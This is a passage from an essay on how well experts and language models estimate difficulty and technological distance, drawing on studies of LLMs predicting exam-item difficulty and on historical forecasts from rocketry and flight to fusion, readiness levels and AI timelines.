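*NLP Methods May Actually Be Better Than Professors at Estimating Question Difficulty* (Zotos, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) compared two of Google's Gemini models with three professors at the University of Groningen. All five estimated what share of students had correctly answered each of 112 true-or-false questions from two artificial intelligence courses. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 models on about 4,200 questions from an American medical licensing exam, a Cambridge English reading test and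 the two parts of the SAT, a college admission test. *Take Out Your Calculators* (Acquaye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 631 questions from a national mathematics assessment of American schoolchildren. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) used two medical exams and included Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in 2026.

The table gives the correlation between estimated and real difficulty. It is 1 if the observer puts the questions in exactly the right order, and 0 if the estimated order is unrelated to the real one.

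| Study | Observer | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Zotos and colleagues | Three professors | −0.01 to 0.24 |
| Zotos and colleagues | Gemini 2.5, one question at a time | 0.28 and 0.35 |
| Li and colleagues | Average of all models | 0.28 |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-5 | 0.34 |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4.1, an older model | 0.44 |
| Acquaye and colleagues | Models asked directly | −0.14 to 0.14 |
| Acquaye and colleagues | Three models pretending to be school classes | 0.75 to 0.82 |
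| Xiong and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | 0.44 and 0.49 |

Models that estimated difficulty directly therefore did better than chance in most tests, but not well, partly because the questions that were hard for people were almost as easy for the models as the rest. In the study by Li and colleagues, at least nine in ten models could answer any given question in 76 percent of the medical set, and in 70 percent of the third that students found hardest. The stronger models' estimates clustered towards the easy end of the scale, so they overestimated how well students would do.

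The models could not use their own difficulties as a guide either, because their ratings predicted their own wrong answers little better than chance. Telling a model to answer like a weak student typically changed its score by less than one percentage point. The models' ratings also agreed more with one another than with the students' results. If several advanced observers give the same estimate of a distance, this may only mean that they share a point of view.

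Acquaye and colleagues had more success by asking each model to answer every question as each of a series of imaginary pupils, who had names and different levels of ability. The share of these pupils who got a question right predicted its difficulty much better than the model's direct estimate did. Models that were weaker at mathematics tended to produce better predictions this way. One of the most successful could solve only 72 percent of the questions itself, while one that solved 92 percent did rather poorly. The pattern is loose, since another model that solved 81 percent did worse than one that solved 93 percent.

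The imaginary pupils also often made different mistakes from the real ones. Their most common wrong answer matched the real pupils' on only 31 to 47 percent of the questions, compared with about 20 to 25 percent for guessing. The method can therefore show which questions are hard without showing why. Someone estimating the distance to a technology would need to know both, because how to remove an obstacle depends on what it is.

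More capable models aren't always worse judges of difficulty. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.1 on average but better on the medical questions, with a correlation of 0.36. Claude Opus 5 reached 0.44 on 201 questions from the same medical set. Xiong and colleagues found that models judged difficulty better when they compared two questions than when they rated one on a scale. The best of the smaller models picked the harder question in about 64 percent of pairs, and in more than 80 percent when the real difference was largest. Similarly, an advanced observer may be able to tell which of two technologies is further away without knowing how far away either is.

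### Whether anyone can correct the estimates

In most of these experiments, the more capable party underestimated how hard the task would be for the less capable one. Salespeople underestimated how long novices would need, tappers overestimated how many songs listeners would recognize, and language models overestimated how well students would do. This is some evidence for a fixed bias, so it makes sense to add time to an expert's estimate of how long a beginner will take on a familiar task.

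The Groningen professors' estimates show why a general correction is still risky. Two of the three were too optimistic about one exam and too pessimistic about the other, so a correction based on the first exam would have made their estimates for the second worse. The third was almost exactly right on average for both exams, but his estimates for individual questions were typically off by 18 or 19 percentage points, and he could hardly tell the hard questions from the easy ones. Three professors are a very small sample, but the example shows that removing an average bias doesn't make individual estimates reliable.

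The experiments also give observers little chance to overestimate the distance. The experimenter chooses the task and usually the method, so nobody can mistake their own method for the only one, as Groves did when he judged the Soviet Union by American plants. The observed tendency to underestimate difficulty may therefore not apply to technologies that people can reach by several routes.

Corrections work better when they use records of how the less capable party has done. Zotos and colleagues had nine language models answer the exam questions, measured how uncertain the models were, and trained a statistical program to predict students' results from that uncertainty. The program was trained on fewer than 50 questions in each course and achieved correlations of 0.81 and 0.58. It was tested on only about a dozen new questions per course, so these figures are imprecise. In a larger project,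 *Synthetic Student Responses* (2026), a program trained on real students' answers reached about 0.78 on new questions. Correcting estimates of technological distance in the same way would require records of many societies that had attempted comparable technologies from similar starting points, and nobody has such records for a people with bows and arrows.

### From minutes to centuries

All of these tasks last minutes or hours and concern individuals, while the distance argument is often about whole societies over decades or centuries. As Klurl argued, a society can complete projects that none of its members could manage alone. On the other hand, novices learning to use a phone already have a finished one, while the builders of a new technology have to find out what to build, and nobody can tell them when they have gone wrong.

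Over a long series of steps, errors in the same direction add up to much more than independent errors of the same size. Suppose that 25 steps take 10 years each, and that an observer's estimate for each step is typically off by 5 years in either direction. If these errors are independent, most of them cancel out, and the total will typically be off by only 25 years out of 250. But if the observer underestimates every step by half, the total will be 125 years too short. Errors such as forgetting what beginners don't know are likely to affect many steps in the same direction. The experiments show that such errors exist, but they can't measure how large the errors are over centuries.

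The expert still has two advantages over an observer who lacks the capability. He knows the technology is possible, so he can't repeat Admiral Leahy's mistake of dismissing the atomic bomb months before it exploded. He also knows at least one complete route. If the builders can follow that route, they need no more steps than it contains, though they may find a shorter one he doesn't know.

A skilled person's knowledge is most useful for the weak conclusion, which requires only one route that the builders could complete in time. To conclude that a technology is far off, he would have to consider every route open to them, including those his own people never tried. Both conclusions also depend on how fast the builders work, and people who faced the same difficulties more recently may be better judges of that.

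## Forecasts made in advance from the distance still to cover

Forecasts about whole technologies take decades to check, whereas an experimenter can check a salesperson's estimate against a novice's actual time within hours. Some technology forecasts are now old enough to compare with what happened.

### Rockets and satellites on paper

In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky argued that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before any rocket reached space. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), an essay from a research organization that studies trends in AI, treats this as a success of exploratory engineering. Tsiolkovsky's equation gives the speed that a rocket gains by burning its fuel:

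speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(mass with fuel / mass without fuel).

A rocket must reach about 11.2 kilometres a second to leave the Earth for good. If it burns liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen, its exhaust moves at about 4.5 kilometres a second, so it must weigh e^(11.2/4.5), or about 12, times as much at launch as after burning its fuel. A 12-tonne rocket could therefore send off one tonne, including its own engine and empty tanks. Gunpowder exhaust moves at roughly 1 kilometre a second, so sending off the same tonne would take a rocket of about 73,000 tonnes. The real masses would be higher, because air resistance and gravity slow the rocket as it climbs, but the comparison rules out gunpowder and leaves liquid fuel as a possible route.

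The equation doesn't predict when anybody will build the pumps, cool the engine or pay for the work. Even the figure of 41 years depends on which milestone ends the count. It ends in 1944, when a German V-2 reached space, but rising to 100 kilometres takes only about 1.4 kilometres a second. The first satellite went into orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, and the first craft to escape the Earth's gravity flew two years after that.

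In 1945, the writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed that three satellites could relay radio, television and telephone calls to almost the whole world. A satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator takes one day to circle the Earth, so it stays over the same spot. Epoch AI puts Clarke about 19 years ahead, which matches the launch of the first satellite in such an orbit in 1964. In a letter to the magazine Wireless World in February 1945, Clarke placed the idea perhaps half a century in the future, about 30 years too late. He also pictured the relays as space stations with crews, one of the hardest parts of his proposal, but crews proved unnecessary because later electronics could run for years without repair.

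Epoch AI admits that it chose these examples to illustrate its point and that including failures might make the record look much worse. Failures are also hard to recognize. Engineers have had designs for machines that assemble products molecule by molecule since the 1980s, and nobody has built one, but this doesn't count as a failed forecast because the designs claimed only that such machines were possible.

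### Wilbur Wright's two forecasts

Wilbur Wright tried to judge the distance to powered flight once before he had an aeroplane and once after. In the summer of 1901, he and his brother Orville tested a large glider in North Carolina. According to the Wright Brothers Aeroplane Company, an online museum, the wings produced about a third of the lift they had calculated, and when Wilbur tried to turn one way, the nose swung the other. One glide covered almost 400 feet, and Octave Chanute, a visiting engineer, assured them that nobody had done better.

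The brothers were discouraged anyway. Wilbur later wrote that they had considered "the progress made and the distance yet to go" and regarded the experiments as a failure. At the time, he predicted that people would fly some day, but not within the brothers' lifetime. Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* quotes this account and notes that the prediction grew in the retelling, since Orville remembered it as a thousand years. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission gives both versions. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright* reproduces a third, in which Wilbur confesses to having told Orville that flight would take fifty years. The number is uncertain because all three versions were recalled after the brothers had succeeded.

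The Wright brothers flew on 17 December 1903, 28 months after leaving their 1901 camp. Their glides that year had been disappointing partly because they relied on other people's published figures for lift. They already suspected this, and in the autumn they built a small wind tunnel and measured model wings themselves. But in August Wilbur couldn't tell whether the cause was a wrong number or a much deeper difficulty, and the remaining distance looked the same to him either way.

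Wilbur claimed to have avoided all predictions ever since, but he made at least one more. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, written on New Year's Day 1908, Wright (1908) said he still believed that anyone working independently would need at least five years to solve the problem of flight. He had compared a French machine of 1906 with those of 1907 and found little advance. Twelve days after the letter, Henri Farman flew a closed circuit of one kilometre in France. The Wrights had made comparable flights more than three years earlier, and Farman's machine still turned clumsily, so Wilbur could argue that this wasn't a full solution. But in July 1909 Louis Blériot crossed the English Channel in an aeroplane of his own design. By then French builders had watched Wilbur fly, so we can't know how long they would have needed without him.

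Aviation enthusiasts in France had made the opposite mistake. Two years before Wilbur's letter, three of them predicted that someone there would surpass the Wrights within three months. In his letter of 16 January, Wilbur attributed such forecasts to the principle that what one person can do, others can do. That principle is a good reason to expect others to succeed, but not to expect them to succeed within three months.

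### Fusion power

In November 1952, the United States exploded the first hydrogen bomb, which released energy by fusing light nuclei. A fusion power station seemed to need only a way of doing the same thing slowly. Fission was an encouraging precedent, because a Soviet plant was using it to supply electricity by 1954, nine years after the first atomic bomb.

In August 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha opened a United Nations conference in Geneva on peaceful uses of atomic energy. He pointed out that nothing in known science showed controlled fusion to be impossible. He called the technical problems formidable but predicted that people would find a method "within the next two decades", as quoted by Gateway House, an Indian research institute. Time's *The Atomic Future* reported that some scientists thought him highly optimistic, but that he insisted he was being conservative. Scientific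 American called the forecast one of the conference's major surprises. According to an anecdote in Modern Power Systems, when a journalist asked him a couple of years later how long it would take now, he answered "Twenty minus two", keeping his original date, unlike the people who kept saying the Soviet bomb was five years away.

The precedent was misleading because fission and fusion developed in opposite orders. Fermi achieved a controlled fission reaction in 1942, before the fission bomb, so the hardest part of a fission power station already existed when the bomb was built. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb to squeeze and heat its fuel, which has to hold together for less than a millionth of a second. A fusion power station has to heat a thin gas to more than 100 million degrees and keep it from touching the walls. In December 1955, four months after Bhabha's speech, the British engineer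 John Lawson worked out in a secret report how long such a gas must keep its heat. At the densities that magnetic fields can hold, it must do so for a few seconds, but the machines of the time lost the heat in thousandths of a second or less.

Researchers then found one obstacle after another:

- The hot gas twisted and broke out of the magnetic fields.
- Turbulence carried heat out of the gas much faster than simple theory predicted.
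- The neutrons from fusion weaken the surrounding metal.
- One of the two fuels, tritium, hardly occurs in nature, so a power station has to produce its own.
- The whole plant has to generate more electricity than it consumes, at a price that customers will pay.

In January 1958 British researchers announced that a machine named ZETA had probably produced fusion, but withdrew the claim within months. In December 2022 an American laboratory got 3.15 million joules of fusion energy from a pellet hit with 2.05 million joules of laser light, though the lasers had drawn about 300 million joules from the electricity grid. ITER, the largest international project, announced in 2024 that it would begin full operation with tritium in 2039. As of 2026, half a century after Bhabha's date, no power station runs on fusion.

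Bhabha's forecast failed partly because his list of problems was incomplete and partly because governments weren't willing to pay for everything on it. An American government plan of 1976 projected a demonstration plant in about 1990 with the largest budget and never with the smallest, and actual funding was close to the smallest. The plan may have been too optimistic even for the largest budget, which the government never provided.

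### Readiness levels

Engineers who manage large projects have tried to standardize how they judge a technology's distance from completion. In *Technology Readiness Levels at 40*, Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar trace the usual method to NASA in the 1970s and describe it as a standard in many industries. The method assigns a technology to one of nine levels. At level 1 somebody has observed the basic principle, at level 6 a prototype works in realistic conditions, and at level 9 the finished system has worked in actual use.

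Technology readiness levels are in order, but the distances between them aren't equal. Jackson, Ho and colleagues (2015) point out in *Calibrating the Technology Readiness Level (TRL) scale using NASA mission data* that the scale has no consistent unit, and that the size of a step can differ from one technology to another. A technology at level 6 is further along than one at level 3, but we can't infer that half the work remaining at level 3 has been done.

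One way to turn readiness levels into dates is to look up how long past projects took to move between them. *Using TRLs to Predict the Future of Nuclear Weapons* (Metcalf, Schendt and Vera, 2022) does this for early-stage programmes in the American nuclear stockpile. Its Monte Carlo simulation repeatedly draws durations at random from the historical record and adds them up, which gives a range of possible dates.

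Suppose that three transitions remain, and that transitions in earlier projects took one, two or six years, equally often. The 27 combinations average nine years. A manager who plans on the middle value of two years for each transition will promise six years and be late in 19 of the 27 cases, or 70 percent. In seven of the 27, the project will take 13 years or more. The simulation includes these cases only if earlier projects ran into the same kind of trouble and somebody recorded it. If the records include only projects that reached the next level, they omit those that managers cancelled after ten years of failure, and the forecast is too early.

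Records are also scarce. Dubos, Saleh and Braun analysed past space programmes in *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design* because government auditors had repeatedly blamed delays on immature technology. In *Technology Readiness Levels and Space Program Schedule Change*, Conrow re-examined a sample of 28 NASA programmes, which left only a handful at each starting level. Kenley and El-Khoury (2012) found that the times between levels were statistically similar at NASA and the Department of Energy, which suggests that one organization could use another's records. But with small samples, a test can easily miss a real difference.

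Even projects that are well under way run late. The auditing office of the United States Congress reported that, as of May 2019, NASA's major projects had an average launch delay of 13 months and cost almost 28 percent more than planned (GAO 2020). Conditions for forecasting were favourable, since NASA had chosen the design, had the money and had committed to finishing. A delay of about a year is small compared with the errors in forecasts of flight and fusion, where the forecasters didn't know what the remaining problems were.

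### What counts as arrival

People can agree about a machine's progress and still disagree about whether it has arrived. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, many bad predictions come from confusing four processes:

- A new research idea usually takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer.
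- Excitement can spread through the business press within months.
- A well-engineered product takes 20 years or more to reach mass use if it is software, and longer if it is hardware.
- Reshaping the economy takes more than 50 years of continuous use on a large scale.

Brooks first heard a talk about a car that drove itself on a motorway near Munich in 1987. A competition run by the American military in 2007 persuaded many people that such cars were practical, and in 2012 Brooks rode in a Google prototype on a Californian highway. In 2026 its successor, Waymo, had permission to operate about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny share of the cars in the city. A prediction in 1987 that cars would drive themselves within 25 years would have been right about a prototype but wrong about the cars nearly everyone used.

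Brooks supports his time scales with examples rather than a sample of technologies, and some products have spread faster. Most American adults owned a smartphone about six years after the first iPhone went on sale in 2007. Mobile networks already covered the country, so phone makers didn't have to wait for them to be built. His figures are therefore more useful as a reminder to specify which event a forecast refers to than for estimating when it will happen.

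### Hanson's share of the distance

Wilbur Wright compared the progress made with the distance yet to go. Robin Hanson turned the same comparison into a method for AI in 2012. Hanson, in *AI Progress Estimate*, suggests asking experienced researchers how far their field has come in the last 20 years, as a share of the distance from its starting point to human ability. If the share is f and the pace stays constant, the remaining time is

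20 × (1 − f) / f years.

Hanson had worked in AI from 1985 to 1993, and his own estimate was 5 to 10 percent. That implies another 180 to 380 years, and he concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. He insisted that people judge the field as researchers had defined it 20 years earlier, because anyone looking back can redraw its boundaries around whatever succeeded. Over the next five years he put the question to other experts he met. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey*, from a research group that studies AI forecasts, collects the answers. The last column here applies the formula to some of them:

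| Year | Expert | Subfield | Share covered in 20 years | Years left at the same pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | 380 |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | 180 |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | 80 |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Less than 1% | More than 1,980 |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Less than 1% | More than 1,980 |
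| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | 180 |

Nobody can measure the share directly, and small differences in it change the forecast date enormously. An expert who answers 1 percent instead of 2 adds a thousand years to the forecast.

The method also depends on a steady pace. If a field has covered 5 percent of the distance in 20 years, it needs another 380 years at that pace, but only about 48 if the pace doubles every ten years from then on. Hanson's first respondents had noticed no acceleration, but Dollar had. Kautz reported it for the five years before 2016, a period in which neural networks, programs that learn from examples, began to outperform older methods.

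AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) applies the same arithmetic to a larger survey, in which 107 machine learning researchers answered a similar question in 2016. Their answers imply a median of 36 years from 2020, compared with 372 for Hanson's respondents. Much of the gap seems to come from differences in experience. The figure is 24 years for researchers with less than ten years in their field, 86 for those with at least ten, and 142 for those with at least 20, though only eight people were in that last group. Newcomers may exaggerate recent progress. But if most of the progress really was recent, the veterans' estimates average in the slower years before it, and the newcomers' estimates better reflect the current pace.

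People can also hold both views at once. Grace (2015) observed in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* that AI researchers expected human-level AI in 30 or 40 years when surveys asked them for a date, but the shares they reported implied centuries. This conflict disappeared in the 2016 survey, because the direct question also gave a median of 36 years from 2020.

One part of Hanson's forecast can be checked by late 2026. If progress had been steady, Cardie's figure would put natural language processing 33 percent of the way to human ability in 2026, up from 20 percent in 2013. Language models now hold long conversations, write working programs and answer nearly all the questions in difficult professional exams. That is hard to describe as a third of the way, even for someone who gives heavy weight to their mistakes. Progress in robotic grasping has been slower. Hanson's date for human-level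 AI remains untested, because it lies beyond 2100 and he expected such AI to require most subfields. But the constant pace he assumed has already failed for language, where some of his respondents could see the pace changing.

### Whether insiders can feel the distance

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson still puts AI at least a century away and expects concrete signs of trouble to appear before it is too late to act. Yudkowsky had argued against relying on such signs in an essay that MIRI, the research institute where he works, announced in its *October 2017 Newsletter*.

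Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* begins with a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke drifted into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75 percent of the time, while those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded 10 percent of the time. Yudkowsky thinks people hesitate because they fear looking foolish, and that a fire alarm helps mainly by letting everyone know that everyone else has heard it. He expects no event to do this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, because people will be able to explain away every sign short of AGI itself.

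He cites Wilbur Wright's estimate of fifty years and Fermi's doubts in 1939 to show that a technology can feel remote even to the people who are about to build it. In his view, not seeing how to do something feels the same two years before success as it does fifty years before. He adds that people outside the leading project know even less, since progress depends on whoever has the best ideas and not on what the average researcher knows.

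He also thinks researchers estimate how long AGI would take with their current tools. He suggests that a single graduate student in machine learning can do in a week what the whole field could barely do five years earlier. Researchers don't notice their work getting easier, because their employers pay them to attempt whatever is still hard.

Most members of a conference panel agreed that AGI was very far off. Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive achievement they were confident nobody would manage within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One chose a robot that unloads a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other chose a score of 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, sentences in which it takes common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. Programs were then scoring 50 to 60 percent. Within months the best score was about 70 percent, and by 2019 it had passed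 90.

If a technology needs a hundred similar steps in sequence, someone can be confident that it won't arrive within ten years even if they don't know which steps people will finish in the next two. So it doesn't quite follow, as Yudkowsky concludes, that people who can't say what is impossible in two years have no basis for saying what is impossible in ten. The panel's silence is good evidence that its members couldn't locate the limit of what was possible in two years, but weaker evidence against their belief that AGI lay well beyond that limit. To justify that belief, they would need some reason to think that many steps remained, and Yudkowsky complains that they offered only their own sense of difficulty.

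One reader replied that insiders who fail to see a breakthrough coming may still be reasoning well. Someone rolling a twenty-sided die until it lands on 1 always expects to need 20 more rolls, even just before the 1 comes up. This argument applies to a search for an unknown discovery, such as fission before 1938, but not to the MAUD committee in 1941, which knew most of what remained to be done.

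Yudkowsky also mentions a survey in which one group of AI researchers gave a median of 121 years until machines could do every occupation, while another gave 44 years until they could do every task. He takes this as a sign that the respondents weren't using any model of progress. Readers pointed out that the first group had already estimated when several particular occupations would be automated. They may have put "all occupations" later to be consistent with those estimates, and that possibility makes the gap slightly weaker evidence for his view.

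Grace (2021) disputes the comparison with fire alarms. She argues that people became willing to worry about climate change, the ozone hole and nuclear weapons without any single moment that made it acceptable, and that opinion can shift gradually as evidence builds up and more respected people speak out. A critic replied that the slow response to COVID-19 shows how badly people coordinate without an alarm. Neither argument helps anyone judge how far away AGI is.

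Yudkowsky writes that knowing AGI to be decades away would require knowing which pieces are missing and how hard each is to obtain, and that people will probably not know this until they have all the pieces. The same ignorance counts against a confident forecast that AGI is close, and he doesn't claim to know that it is. He argues that people should start preparing now even if AGI is far off, just as they would if astronomers saw an alien fleet that would arrive in thirty years.

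### Estimating difficulty for a workforce of AIs

In July 2026 Epoch AI proposed a different use of exploratory engineering. Some writers expect that a few years after AI takes over AI research, it will produce molecular machines and spacecraft that travel at close to the speed of light. Epoch AI finds it plausible that AI could improve that quickly, but notes that hardly anyone has worked out how hard the other technologies are. It suggests three steps:

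1. Choose a technology and define it concretely, for example a probe that lands in another star system, copies itself from local materials and sends the copies onward.
2. State assumptions about the AI: how many workers there are, how fast they think and what machinery they control.
3. Estimate how long these workers would need, or what resources they would use.

The second step fills a gap in the distance argument by specifying who will do the work and how many workers there are. It also makes the physical part of the work easier to see. Suppose a technology needs 20 years of human thinking and 10 years of experiments and construction, one after the other. Workers who think 100 times as fast finish the thinking in about ten weeks, but the project still takes just over ten years unless they find a way to shorten the rest.

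Epoch AI responds to the objection that people have already made forecasts of this kind by saying that most of them studied something else. Economists ask how AI would affect total output, but an economy a hundred times as large might or might not be able to send people to the stars. Others point out that fruit flies can double their numbers in days, which shows that physical things can multiply quickly but not that factories can. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg combined a 1980s probe design with a procedure for taking planets apart and argued that humanity could start colonizing the reachable universe within decades, but they made no explicit assumptions about an AI workforce. The only public example Epoch AI knows of is by Damon Binder, who designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plenty of robots and found that it could double in size in weeks.

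On the second objection, that the future is too uncertain, Epoch AI cites Tsiolkovsky and Clarke. It rightly adds that showing a plausible route is easier than naming a date. But the third step requires a length of time, which neither man's calculations supplied.

Critics may also object that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do, just as a chess beginner can't predict a grandmaster's moves. Epoch AI responds by modeling something weaker, such as a billion AIs that each match the best human experts at almost every mental task. If they could build molecular machines within a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could too. But an analyst who concludes that the weaker AIs would fail can't assume the same of smarter ones, which might find a route the analyst never considered, just as Bohr had not considered plutonium in 1939.
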